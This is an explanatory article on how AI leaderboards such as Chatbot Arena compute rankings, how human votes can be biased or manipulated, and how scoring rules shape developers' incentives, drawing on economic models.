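When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry gives the same ranking as average win rate. In the example, A averages 65% against the other two and B averages 55%. Fleisig and colleagues connect this to the Borda count, an election method in which a candidate earns a point for every rival a voter places lower. A well-known weakness of the Borda count is that the order of two candidates can depend on who else is running. Without C, A and B would be tied.

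Fleisig and colleagues looked for this effect in about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Including or excluding one developer's family of models moved other models by up to four places relative to each other. Removing the same number of randomly chosen battles also caused some of that movement, so part of it was noise.

The models also have to be connected by battles. If they formed two groups with no battles between them, every score in one group could rise by 200 points without making the recorded votes any less probable. On Arena, old and new models are almost always linked through other models that have battled both. Retiring models leaves fewer of these links, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises the practice.

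### Categories and style control

Arena also publishes rankings for categories such as coding and hard prompts. An AI model labels the prompts, and Arena fits the same formula to the votes in each category. A programmer will usually learn more from the coding ranking than from the overall one, but the coding ranking is less precise because it uses fewer votes. A category with a tenth of the votes has intervals about three times as wide.

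Style control deals with a different problem, the effect of an answer's length and formatting on votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) notes that in the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people's experience with them suggested. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, attributes this partly to voters liking long answers with a lot of formatting.

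They added terms for style to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄)))

Here β is a model's strength on a different scale, where one unit equals about 174 Arena points. Each z measures how the two answers differ in one of four features (length, headings, bold text or lists), and the matching γ measures how much voters care about that feature. For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, so 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. The β and γ values are estimated together, and the β values become the style-controlled scores.

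Length mattered far more than the other three features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first. Changes this large mean that much of the earlier order came from how the models wrote.

The corrected ranking may still be wrong. Li and colleagues give the example of a reasoning problem, where an answer that sets out its steps will be both longer and better. The correction would then lower the model's rating for giving a better answer. It also uses one γ for all models, which assumes that extra length helps each model equally.

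Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since May it has counted those votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias. The new votes also changed what the leaderboard measures, because these chats contain more coding and harder, longer prompts.

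### Whether voters reward style over correctness

Tone influences votes too. Arena used a Google model to label the tone of answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, as often as a model with a 100-point lead would win. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Correcting for tone and emojis as well as formatting lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7.

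These figures are observational and may exaggerate the effect of tone, because the cheerful models may also have been better models. A warm tone is also different from flattery. A model can correct a mistake enthusiastically or calmly agree with something false, and Arena's labels wouldn't detect the calm agreement.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made AI judges noticeably better at assessing it, but didn't significantly improve crowd workers' judgments. This suggests that many people don't catch errors even when accuracy has its own score. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and has a commercial interest in paid experts, goes further and describes Arena's voters as people who skim for two seconds and pick whatever looks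 impressive.

By contrast, Chiang and colleagues compared a sample of Arena votes with experts' judgements and found good agreement. Both findings could be true, because a voter can easily see that a program doesn't run or that an answer has ignored the question, but may miss a false date in a fluent paragraph. As models improve, fewer of their mistakes are obvious, so agreement in 2024 is only weak evidence about votes on the best models of 2026.

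Arena has answered such criticism mainly with statistical corrections, and it publishes its code and part of its data so that others can check them. None of the corrections tests whether an answer is true. If voters prefer a false answer to a correct one of the same length, layout and tone, the false answer gets full credit.

### How few votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes they would have to delete to change which model ranked first. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and refitted the whole ranking to confirm the result.

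Deleting two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes from the GPT-4 era moved GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much lower-ranked model, once to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and once to a model ranked 45th. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote changes the scores more when its result is less expected. A model that is 400 points ahead should win 91% of the time, so a defeat moves its score about ten times as much as a victory does.

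| Votes or games | Deletions that change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

This is a worst case, since deleting two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The top two models were also practically level to begin with. Basketball results are fragile by this measure too, yet few people would call them uninformative about the teams. But the finding does add to what the confidence intervals show, because in some arenas a model was the sole leader even after allowing for its interval, and deleting a small share of the votes still took that status away.

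MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because of the experts and the questions. But MT-bench also had only six models, and the gaps between models tend to be larger when there are fewer of them. The researchers recommend asking voters how confident they are, removing prompts that don't distinguish between models, and checking votes more carefully.

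### Vote rigging and the defences against it

Someone can promote a model by voting for it dishonestly if they can tell which anonymous answer it wrote. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers at Google and several universities, working with Arena's developers, showed that simple classifiers could recognise a chosen model's writing with more than 95% accuracy.

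The researchers then simulated attacks on a copy of 1.7 million real votes. Raising the second-placed model to first took 696 dishonest votes, and raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. The attacker would need far more prompts than votes, about 45,000 in the first case and 206,000 in the second, because any one model appears in only a small share of battles.

Min and colleagues found a more efficient way to manipulate the ranking. The Bradley–Terry fit calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also help the target, for instance by lowering the score of a rival just above it. In a simulation where the attacker always knew which models were answering, 20,000 manipulated battles raised a target by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 places when the attacker used only the target's own battles. In a smaller and more realistic test with 25 models,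 the stronger version of the method raised targets by 5 places on average. Most of the targets were some way down the ranking, where many models have similar scores and a small change in score can move a model several places.

Fleisig and colleagues found similar results with newer methods. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes to their 100,000 real ones moved some models up by 20 places, although models in second to fourth place were hard to move. Climbing two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 strategic votes. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes on the leaderboard, so the same climb on a leaderboard with five million votes might take around 100,000 strategic votes. Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are easier to manipulate.

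A group can manipulate the ranking with sincere votes by asking many questions in an area where its favourite does well, such as a particular language. This raised models by up to 15 places. Developers could also exploit the weakness of the Borda count by adding entries that their own model beats more easily than its rivals do. This method alone also raised models by up to 15 places, and the two together raised them by up to 45.

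All of these attacks were simulated. When *Exploring and Mitigating* appeared in January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard. That is only mildly reassuring, because a careful attack would be hard to notice.

The main defence is to make cheating expensive. Without protection, an attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the classifier. Arena already had bot detection and limits on each user's activity, and in 2025 it was adding logins and more checks that users are human. Refusing to count repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per prompt, because the attacker would have to retrain the classifier each time. At 45,000 prompts, moving from second place to first would then cost about $99,000. This defence works less well against developers, because they could recognise their own model's text by other means, such as a hidden watermark.

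Arena can also look for suspicious voting. In Min and colleagues' simulation, suspending users who kept pressing the same button removed 80% of the gain from the crudest attack. Chiang and colleagues proposed comparing each user's votes with past votes on the same pairs, but an attacker who mostly votes like everyone else can avoid detection. Publishing slightly altered scores would help catch people who follow the public ranking when they vote to blend in, but it would also give everyone else a less accurate table.

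Another option is to discard votes that contradict a clear expectation. Even at the strictest setting Min and colleagues tried, the attacker gained 6 or 7 places. This filter would also discard honest votes for unexpected winners, which an organiser needs to find out that a score is wrong.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest changing the formula so that wins by highly ranked models count for more. With this change, the largest gain from added entries fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The change therefore limits extreme cases without making the ranking harder to manipulate in general.

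### What a single ranking hides

Even with honest and careful voters, a ranking can serve a large group badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them a, b, c, d, e, f and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. In a second population, tastes are mixed, everyone puts f fourth, and everyone's favourite is a, b or c.

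Both populations produce the same win rate for every pair, with a beating f 60% of the time, for example. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives both the same ranking, from a down to f. In the second population, anyone who tries the top three models will find their favourite among them, but in the first, 40% of people will find only the three models they like least. More votes of the same kind wouldn't help, because pairwise totals can't distinguish the two populations.

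Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability. A top-k list is stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all k models on the list. The limit for a top three is one third, so the list of a, b and c fails in the divided population, where 40% prefer f to all three. The top two would pass, since 40% is below the limit of one half. A ranking is stable only if its top-k list meets the standard for every k.

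The method builds such a ranking by adding models that suit people poorly served by the models already chosen. Each user has to make a number of comparisons that grows roughly in proportion to k, and the later pairs have to be chosen based on that user's earlier votes. Arena's early users cast fewer than three votes each on average, so Arena would have to collect votes differently to use this method.

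Haghtalab and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users, whose tastes they based on 20 prompt categories in real Arena data. When users within a category had very similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry ranking of the top 20 models failed the standard for the top four and the top five. With more variation it failed only for the top five, and with a lot of variation it never failed. Their own rankings always passed. The simulation shows that the problem can arise with realistic differences between categories, but not how many real users it affects.

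A pluralistic ranking is also harder to interpret. A model may rank third because it suits a minority very well, while most people might prefer the model ranked sixth. Category rankings are a simpler remedy when the groups want help with different tasks, such as coding and poetry, but they don't help when two people ask the same question and want different kinds of answer.

### How Arena ranks agents

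An agent may work for an hour and produce a set of files, which makes it hard to compare two agents' work. For its agent ranking, launched in June 2026, Arena replaced pairwise votes with a method it calls causal tracing. People give an agent real work, such as programming or financial analysis, and Arena randomly chooses the agent's parts, including the main model that directs the work. Arena then records outcomes such as whether the agent completes the task and how the user responds.

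Models should be assigned at random because users who picked the model themselves might give the hardest jobs to the one they trusted most, which would lower its success rate. With random assignment, each model gets a similar mix of jobs, so a difference in average results is evidence about the models.

According to Arena's help pages, the main score, Net Improvement, shows how much better or worse a model does than an average one. If users' tasks succeed 60% of the time with one model and 52% with the average model, the first model's improvement on that signal is 8 percentage points. Arena combines several such signals into one number. Arena reorganised the signals into six indexes on 18 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*.

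This approach depends less on quick impressions, but it requires Arena to decide what counts as good work. Its measure of steerability, or how well an agent follows corrections, originally covered only what happened after a user pointed out a mistake, so a model earned nothing for getting things right the first time and had more chances to score if it made many mistakes. In September 2026, Arena changed the rule to include every turn it could judge. In October it made a similar change to its score for handling command-line errors and added an AI judge to decide which errors were the agent's fault. Many models moved on that leaderboard as a result, though the models themselves had not changed.

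## What a good score is worth to a developer

How much such a change in rank matters to a developer depends on who reads the ranking and acts on it. There is good evidence that high scores bring attention, but weaker evidence that they bring money. Much of the evidence about money consists of claims by informed people who give no figures.

### Press coverage

Developers often publicise their own scores. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) reports that Google's chief executive publicised a score of 90.0% for its Gemini model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. The linguist Emily Bender told The Markup that in every case she knew of, the creators of a benchmark had not established that it measures understanding, an objection that takes longer to explain than a score of 90%.

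Journalists also build stories on rankings that developers don't control. In November 2026 the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique started a regular AI barometer and reported in its first headline that Google had taken the lead. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, based this on Arena and on an index from Artificial Analysis, which runs models through a set of standard tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 points on the index, against 59 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Arena, Gemini scored 1526 ± 9 and the third-placed model, Muse Wonder, scored 1513 ± 7. Google got the headline even though those intervals overlap, which under Arena's rule for rank spreads means the votes did not separate first place from third.

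If that is typical, publicity jumps at first place, so taking the lead by one point can be worth far more than rising from ninth to eighth. But this is only one article, and a fairly careful one. Its headline also warns that a single ranking is no longer enough, and Souissi marks which results come from the developers themselves, such as OpenAI's 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber on a cybersecurity test. Research on the press in general is mixed. Baack and colleagues cite one analysis that found AI coverage tends to follow industry sources and often takes their claims at face value, and another, of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, that found reporting doesn't necessarily fuel hype.

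Researchers pay attention to rankings too. To decide which 11 developers to study, Baack and colleagues themselves relied partly on performance in Arena.

### Users and customers

Attention matters more to a developer if it leads to sales. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) states that businesses rely on benchmark claims when deciding what to buy and deploy, but doesn't measure how much. A commentary in *Fortune* (2025) warned executives that picking a model by leaderboard alone could waste their budgets and lead to errors specific to their field. The warning suggests that some companies choose models this way, but doesn't show how many.

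Price probably limits what a few extra points are worth. Souissi puts the cost of a typical agent task at $10.04 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $0.96 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. A company running 20,000 such tasks a month would pay $200,800 with Opus and $19,200 with Terra. The barometer also marks out an "efficiency zone" for IT departments, containing models that score at least 50 on the index and cost less than $2 a task. A buyer who follows this advice uses the score as an entry requirement and then looks at the price. For that buyer, a rise from 49 to 50 points matters far more than a rise from 59 to 60, which is almost the opposite of the emphasis in the headline.

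A single score can also mislead buyers about how useful a model would be to them. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that developers should report results by type of task, so that each organisation can weight them by the work it does. A law firm and a games studio would then rank the same models differently. The more buyers weight results this way, or run trials on their own work, the less an overall rank is worth to a developer.

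Public purchasing could tie scores more closely to money. *More than Marketing?* reports that in the early days of computer benchmarks, public bodies needed standard tests because they had to compare vendors fairly and thoroughly, while private firms could settle for something cheaper and less rigorous. If a government wrote a minimum score into a tender, developers would need that score to bid. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre write in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that benchmarks are becoming central to AI policy, but influence on policy ties scores to money much less directly than a purchasing rule would.

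How many customers a score brings is hard to measure, because a new model usually arrives with a higher score, better abilities, a new price and an advertising campaign, and any of these could explain a rise in sales. The same problem affects comparisons between Arena ranks and traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, since a better model may gain both rank and users without the rank attracting the users.

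Near-ties can help separate the value of a high rank from the value of a better model. When two models are a few points apart on Arena, chance largely decides which comes first, so the two should be similar in quality. If the one listed first regularly gained more customers over the following weeks, the difference would show the value of the rank itself. Changes in scoring rules can help in the same way. Arena's revision of its agent scores in October 2026 moved models that had not changed, so any response from customers would have been a response to the score.

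### Investors, research money and staff

Investors often can't judge a model's quality for themselves, so they have a reason to look at public scores. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on a safety test for mental-health chatbots, lists publicity and funding among the things an evaluation can be used to gain. Aspen Digital says a popular benchmark can also influence which research projects get funded and published. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* notes that developers often use benchmark scores to decide where their own money and resources go. A team whose method raises the score may then get more computing power for its next attempt, even if no outsider hears of the result.

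None of these accounts gives an amount. Economists have begun to study the subject directly. *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, is about how benchmarks affect AI funding.

Investors should care about gaming because it reduces how much of a lead in scores they can expect to be real. In the earlier example of luck in scores, true ability had a standard deviation of 4 points and random error one of 2, so an investor could expect eight points of a ten-point lead to be real. If developers also game the test to different degrees, independently of ability, and this adds variation with a standard deviation of 4, the real share of the lead falls to 16/(16 + 4 + 16), or 44%. The investor should then expect only 4.4 points of the lead to be real.

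This discount lowers the reward for gaming, but it applies to every developer. A developer that earned all ten points honestly also gets credit for only 4.4, because the investor can't tell its model from the others. Each developer then has a reason to game at least a little, to avoid looking worse than it is. Better tests would help honest developers because investors would discount a lead less.

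A high rank may also help a developer recruit, since researchers like to work on successful models and a leaderboard makes that success visible. This is a plausible guess. Pay, computing power, colleagues and the chance to publish matter too, and the companies with the top models tend to be rich enough to offer most of these.

The best indirect evidence for all these rewards is how developers behave. The blogger mercurialsolo points out that articles calling benchmarks broken are now a genre, and that companies know the criticisms but still lead with their scores. The companies evidently expect to gain something from this, though they may be wrong about how much. Each may also be advertising its scores mainly because staying silent would look bad when its rivals advertise theirs.

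### Choosing which tests to show

A developer whose model scores poorly on one test can advertise its score on a different test. If rewards depended on a single agreed test, the developer would have to improve its model or forgo the rewards.

Baack and colleagues found that 112 of 139 model announcements from 2025 featured at least one benchmark. They recorded by hand every test the developers mentioned, and left out longer technical documents because they were interested in what the companies told the general public.

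Only a few tests, such as GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench, were very widely used. Of the 231 benchmarks, about 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release that year. Another 57 or so appeared in more than one release but were each used by only one developer, bringing the single-developer share to 63.2%. At least two developers used the remaining 85 or so.

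These figures somewhat overstate how freely developers swap tests. A benchmark published in November had little time to reappear, and a model that makes videos needs different tests from one that writes code. The data also cover only one year, so they can't show whether developers are swapping tests more often.

Baack and colleagues found that developers also presented the same benchmark as evidence of different abilities, depending on the story they were telling about the model. The researchers therefore had to make their own classification, based on what each benchmark's creators said it measured. Among the 15 most popular benchmarks, every one that tested reasoning and knowledge also included mathematics, so a claim about a model's general reasoning may rest heavily on its mathematical ability. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks in announcements less as standard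 measurements than as flexible ways to tell a story of progress.

An invented case shows how much room this leaves. Two equally good models take 20 independent tests, and each has an even chance of winning any one of them. The probability that a given model wins at least five is

1 − [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + C(20,2) + C(20,3) + C(20,4)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 99.4%

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests from 20. Both developers can therefore almost always publish a list of five tests on which their model beats the other, and every number on both lists will be true. Real test results are correlated, which makes long lists of wins less certain for a model that is weak all round. But real developers also have more than 20 tests to choose from.

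Developers can choose which results to advertise, so any one test puts less pressure on them. A developer that does badly loses only the publicity a good result would have brought. This choice also encourages developers to work on a model's strengths rather than its weaknesses. The same work may produce a record score in a strong area but only bring the model from far behind to slightly behind in a weak one, which gives the developer nothing to advertise.

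Economists have a standard reason to expect that withholding scores won't benefit developers for long. If buyers assume the worst about any missing score, a developer with a mediocre score does better to publish it, and soon only developers with the worst scores have a reason to withhold them. This works only if buyers know which scores to expect. They might notice if a leading company left GPQA Diamond out of an announcement, but they can't conclude anything from the absence of a test that only one rival has ever used.

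A developer can go further and release its own test along with its model. *VERA-MH* considers this sometimes legitimate, for instance when a new model has saturated the older tests or can do something that no existing test covers. But if the new model also comes top of the new test, its developer probably had access to the test during training and optimized for it. People in industry now write much of the testing material. Across the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues collected, 43.9% of authors came from industry and 39.0% from universities. Among benchmarks published in 2025 and featured by Western developers, the industry share was 64.5%.

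Independent rankings make selective reporting harder, because the organisers run the tests and publish bad results along with good ones. Developers can still choose which rankings to publicise. In the November barometer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index and 36th on Arena, while GPT-6.1 Sol ranked fourth and 24th. Both positions may be fair, because the rankings measure different things, but a company in that situation has an obvious reason to promote the higher one.

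### Prizes with a hidden test

A prize fixes the test, the rules and the reward in advance. The ARC Prize is the best-known example in AI. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a pattern in coloured squares, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new case. In 2024 the organisers offered $600,000 for a score of 85% on puzzles the entrants couldn't see. Entries had to run without internet access on limited hardware, and winners had to make their code public.

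Nobody won the $600,000. The highest-scoring team reached 55.5% but chose not to publish its method, so the first-place prize went to a team with 53.5%. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on another hidden set of ARC puzzles, using far more computing power than the competition allowed. OpenAI could not claim the money but presumably didn't mind, since the result made news around the world. The publicity is worth much more than the cash to a company of that size, though the cash may be the main reason a student or small laboratory enters.

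Unlike a rank, a cash prize for reaching a set score rewards improvement mainly when a team is already near that score. Suppose a team expects to score 82% on the hidden test, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Its chance of reaching 85% is about 16%, so a $600,000 prize is worth about $95,000 to it on average. Raising its expected score to 84% increases the chance to 37% and the prize's average value to about $222,000, a gain of about $126,000 for two points. A team that raises its expected score from 60% to 62%, or from 95% to 97%, gains practically nothing.

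On a leaderboard, by contrast, two points matter whenever they move a model past a rival. The competition therefore never ends, and if every developer finds a trick that adds five points, they have all spent money without changing their ranks. With a threshold, one team's progress doesn't hurt another's chances unless only the first team to reach it wins the prize. But teams far below the threshold have no reason to try, so organisers often add smaller awards for the best entries, whatever their score. Teams just below it have a very strong reason to game the test, so a threshold prize needs hidden questions and a check of the winning method even more than a leaderboard does.

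Organisers have to choose the threshold before they know how hard the test will be. On the second version of the ARC puzzles, according to mercurialsolo, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1%. The same model scored 0.37% in an early result on the third version, which consists of small games without instructions. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rule, which squares the model's efficiency relative to a human's. A model that is a tenth as efficient as a person gets 1%, and one that is half as efficient gets 25%. A prize for reaching 25% would thus be much harder to win than it sounds. ARC Prize adjusted its scoring partway through, in April 2026, but once money depends on a threshold, organisers can't easily do this without changing who deserves to be paid.

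### Simulating the whole system

These rewards also affect one another. A high score attracts investment, which pays for training that raises the next score. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates this loop with six developers, a test organiser, the media, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers.

The simulation runs for 40 rounds, each representing about a month. Developers first divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. The organiser then scores every model and publishes a leaderboard, and the developers revise their beliefs about what the tests reward. Random accidents happen, from minor to critical, and the media report on them and on the scores. Customers then decide whether to switch, the regulator decides whether to step in, and funders decide where to put their money. Developers receive that funding in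 the next round. In some runs, fixed rules make all the decisions. In others, language models make the institutions' decisions, for example by acting as a developer's strategy team, while the customers still follow rules.

Each model has six abilities, including coding, communication and safety. A benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus some random error. The published score never falls, to imitate how companies report their best results. Customers choose partly by published scores, but their satisfaction depends on the model's true abilities, weighted by what they need. Dave and colleagues focus mainly on the gap between the score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs are closest to what the benchmark tests.

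A smaller invented example with two abilities and one group of customers shows how the gap arises. The benchmark weights coding at 0.8 and communication at 0.2, while the customers weight them at 0.4 and 0.6.

| Model's abilities | Benchmark score | Customer satisfaction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 90, communication 50 | 82 | 66 | 16 |
| Coding raised to 100 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Communication raised to 60 | 84 | 72 | 12 |

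If both improvements cost the same, a developer who follows the score will work on coding, although customers would prefer the other improvement. Customers still gain four points, but they would have gained six from the other. This gap arises without anyone cheating. The same happens in the simulation when the tests reward a different mix of abilities from the one customers need, and developers learn that working on the test raises scores faster than working on what customers want.

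In Dave and colleagues' simulation, keeping a benchmark's questions and weights private shrank the gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the private version rewarded. Secrecy makes a test harder to study for, but it doesn't correct bad weights. In the invented case, if the private version weights coding and communication equally, the original model scores 70 and the gap falls to 4. If it gives coding a weight of 0.9, the model scores 86 and the gap rises to 20.

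The simulation can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce a result, and researchers can change one rule while keeping the others fixed, which they can't do in the real market. It can't show whether investors or customers respond to scores, or how strongly, because Dave and colleagues wrote those responses into the rules. They also set the customers' needs by hand, and they describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses. The runs with language models make the strategies somewhat more realistic, but there were too few for firm statistics, and a model playing an investment committee may not act like a real one.

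The simulated developers also have less freedom than real ones. The organiser tests every model and publishes every result, so a developer can't omit a test it did badly on or add one of its own. The simulation also leaves out drawbacks of a high score. Dave and colleagues mention that leading developers have tied their deployment decisions to capability thresholds, so a model that does very well on a test of dangerous skills may need more safeguards before its developer can sell it. A company under commercial pressure could therefore prefer a lower score on such a test.

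## How the scoring rule steers developers' effort

The benchmarks in Dave and colleagues' simulation have fixed weights, which the developers gradually work out by comparing their expected and actual scores. A real organiser can choose the weights, knowing that developers will follow them. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which one party (here the organiser) sets a reward and another (the developer) decides where to put its effort.

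### The best weights for a test

Most benchmarks simply average their items, so a question about pop music counts as much as one about drug doses. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, worked out which weights would do the most good once a developer has responded to them. They adapted a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which uses these symbols:

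| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The developer's effort on each activity, such as gathering more text or writing practice examples |
| A | How much each activity raises the score on each item |
| C | How expensive effort is |
| Σ | How much item scores vary by chance, and how far they vary together |
| r | How strongly the developer dislikes risk |
| w | How much society gains from a better score on each item |
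| v | The weight of each item in the published score |

The item scores are Aa plus random error, and the published score is their sum, weighted by v. Effort costs ½aᵀCa, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The developer wants a high score but dislikes both cost and uncertainty, so it chooses a to maximise

vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − ½r vᵀΣv

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives Aᵀv = Ca, so the developer's best choice is a = C⁻¹Aᵀv. The developer therefore works on whatever easily raises heavily weighted items. This effort raises the item scores by Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ is the matrix that Haupt and colleagues call improvability. An item that is easy to improve has a large entry in M, and so does a pair of items that the same activity improves.

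The organiser wants the greatest value to society after subtracting the costs of effort and risk:

wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − ½r vᵀΣv

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives Mw = (M + rΣ)v, and therefore

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

With only one item, this becomes v* = xw/(x + rs), where x is the item's improvability and s is the variance of its random error. If w = 1, the best weight is 0.8 for an item with x = 4 and rs = 1, but 0.2 for an item with x = 1 and rs = 4. Society values the two items equally, but the first should count four times as much because it is easier to improve and its score is less noisy.

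Giving the noisy item its full weight of 1 would do harm, because the developer would take on more risk than the improvement is worth. The net benefit is xv − ½(x + rs)v², which is 0.1 at the best weight of 0.2 but −1.5 at a weight of 1. If the developer didn't mind risk, r would be zero and the best weights would equal society's values, however noisy the items were.

With several items, even an item with no value of its own can deserve some weight. Suppose that only item 1 matters to society, that M is 4 for each item and 2 for the pair, and that the noise term rΣ is 4 for item 1 and 1 for item 2. The formula gives weights of 0.44 and 0.22. Item 2 gets weight because some of the work that improves it also improves item 1, and its score shows the results of that work more reliably.

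### An audit of existing questions

Haupt and colleagues then examined OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests. It includes MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the sensible ending to a short description), PIQA (physical common sense) and ARC-Challenge (school science, unrelated to the ARC Prize puzzles). They looked for stand-ins for value, improvability and noise.

To measure value, Haupt and colleagues used a survey in which 1,500 workers said which tasks they would like AI to automate and where they wanted to stay involved. A language model judged which of 24 kinds of mental work each question draws on most. Only 6% of the weight on the automation measure went to activities where workers welcome both automation and AI assistance, while 27–29% went to activities where they want little or no AI. For every maths question, some general-knowledge question did at least as well on both measures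 of value and better on one. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that a survey of workers leaves out students, scientists and consumers, so the result is a poor reason to drop mathematics from a test.

The researchers measured improvability by comparing versions of a small model that had received different amounts of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked answers, was the cheapest way to improve on 50.3% of questions. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for correct answers, was cheapest for 35.4%. More of the initial training on text was cheapest for the other 14.3%, and the median cost of improving on those questions was 29 times that for the questions where fine-tuning was cheapest.

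These shares depend on rough prices. The fine-tuning price includes generating the examples but not training on them, while the initial training price includes the computing but not the text. The fine-tuning examples were also all maths problems, and a developer trying to improve a model at philosophy would use something else.

Haupt and colleagues suggest that a plain average pushes developers towards questions where fine-tuning can raise their scores, and that better weights would reduce this. The weighting formula alone doesn't support the claim that better weights would help. If two questions are equally valuable and equally noisy, the formula gives more weight to the one where raising scores takes less effort. It would therefore push developers further towards fine-tuning unless the questions that take less effort were also less valuable or noisier.

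The noise estimates come from eight copies of an even smaller model, trained from different random starting points. Scores on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge varied most between copies. After an adjustment for difficulty, HellaSwag still had about three times as much noise as MMLU. This may be because its wrong endings were written so that weak models would pick them, so a slight change in a model's probabilities can change its answer.

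The audit identifies weak questions but doesn't produce a set of weights, because that would require a value for r, which Haupt and colleagues leave to later work. The models they used are also thousands of times cheaper to train than the leading ones, and the questions that are noisiest for a tiny model may be easy and reliable for a large one.

### Abilities that nobody tests

Tasks left out of a test have zero weight in its score. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study an organiser who knows of only some of the tasks that matter and a developer who may know of others. If the organiser publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer gains nothing by working on tasks that aren't on it.

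An organiser can do better by keeping the list of tasks private and drawing one at random. The developer then has to prepare for every task it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the organiser has never thought of. If the developer's guesses match what society needs, the model that it expects to do best on the test is also the best model for society.

The advantage fades as the developer sees which tasks appear. Truong and colleagues prove that, if the developer starts with ideal guesses, the loss to society after it has seen m tasks is at most

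4Bm / (m + F)

where F is the number of tasks that exist and B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and each round reveals 20. After five rounds the bound is 0.36B. After 17 rounds it exceeds B, and since the loss can never be larger than B, the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Revealing fewer tasks per round slows this down but makes the scores noisier. The other remedy is to keep adding new kinds of task, because new questions of the old kinds are not enough. When LiveBench replaces a maths competition problem with a newer one, memorised answers become less useful, but developers still know that the test includes competition mathematics.

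### When the reward depends on rank

In Haupt and colleagues' setup, a developer earns a little more for each extra point, but on a leaderboard a point may matter only if it moves a model past a rival. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats this as a game. Each developer has a model whose underlying quality the organiser can't see. The organiser announces how the test will work, and the developers then simultaneously decide how much extra training to do for that test alone. Each receives a reward for its rank and pays for its extra training.

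They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. They make three main assumptions about training:

- With equal training, the better model scores higher.
- Each extra bit of training helps less than the one before, and scores eventually level off.
- The extra training a weaker model needs to match a stronger one doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

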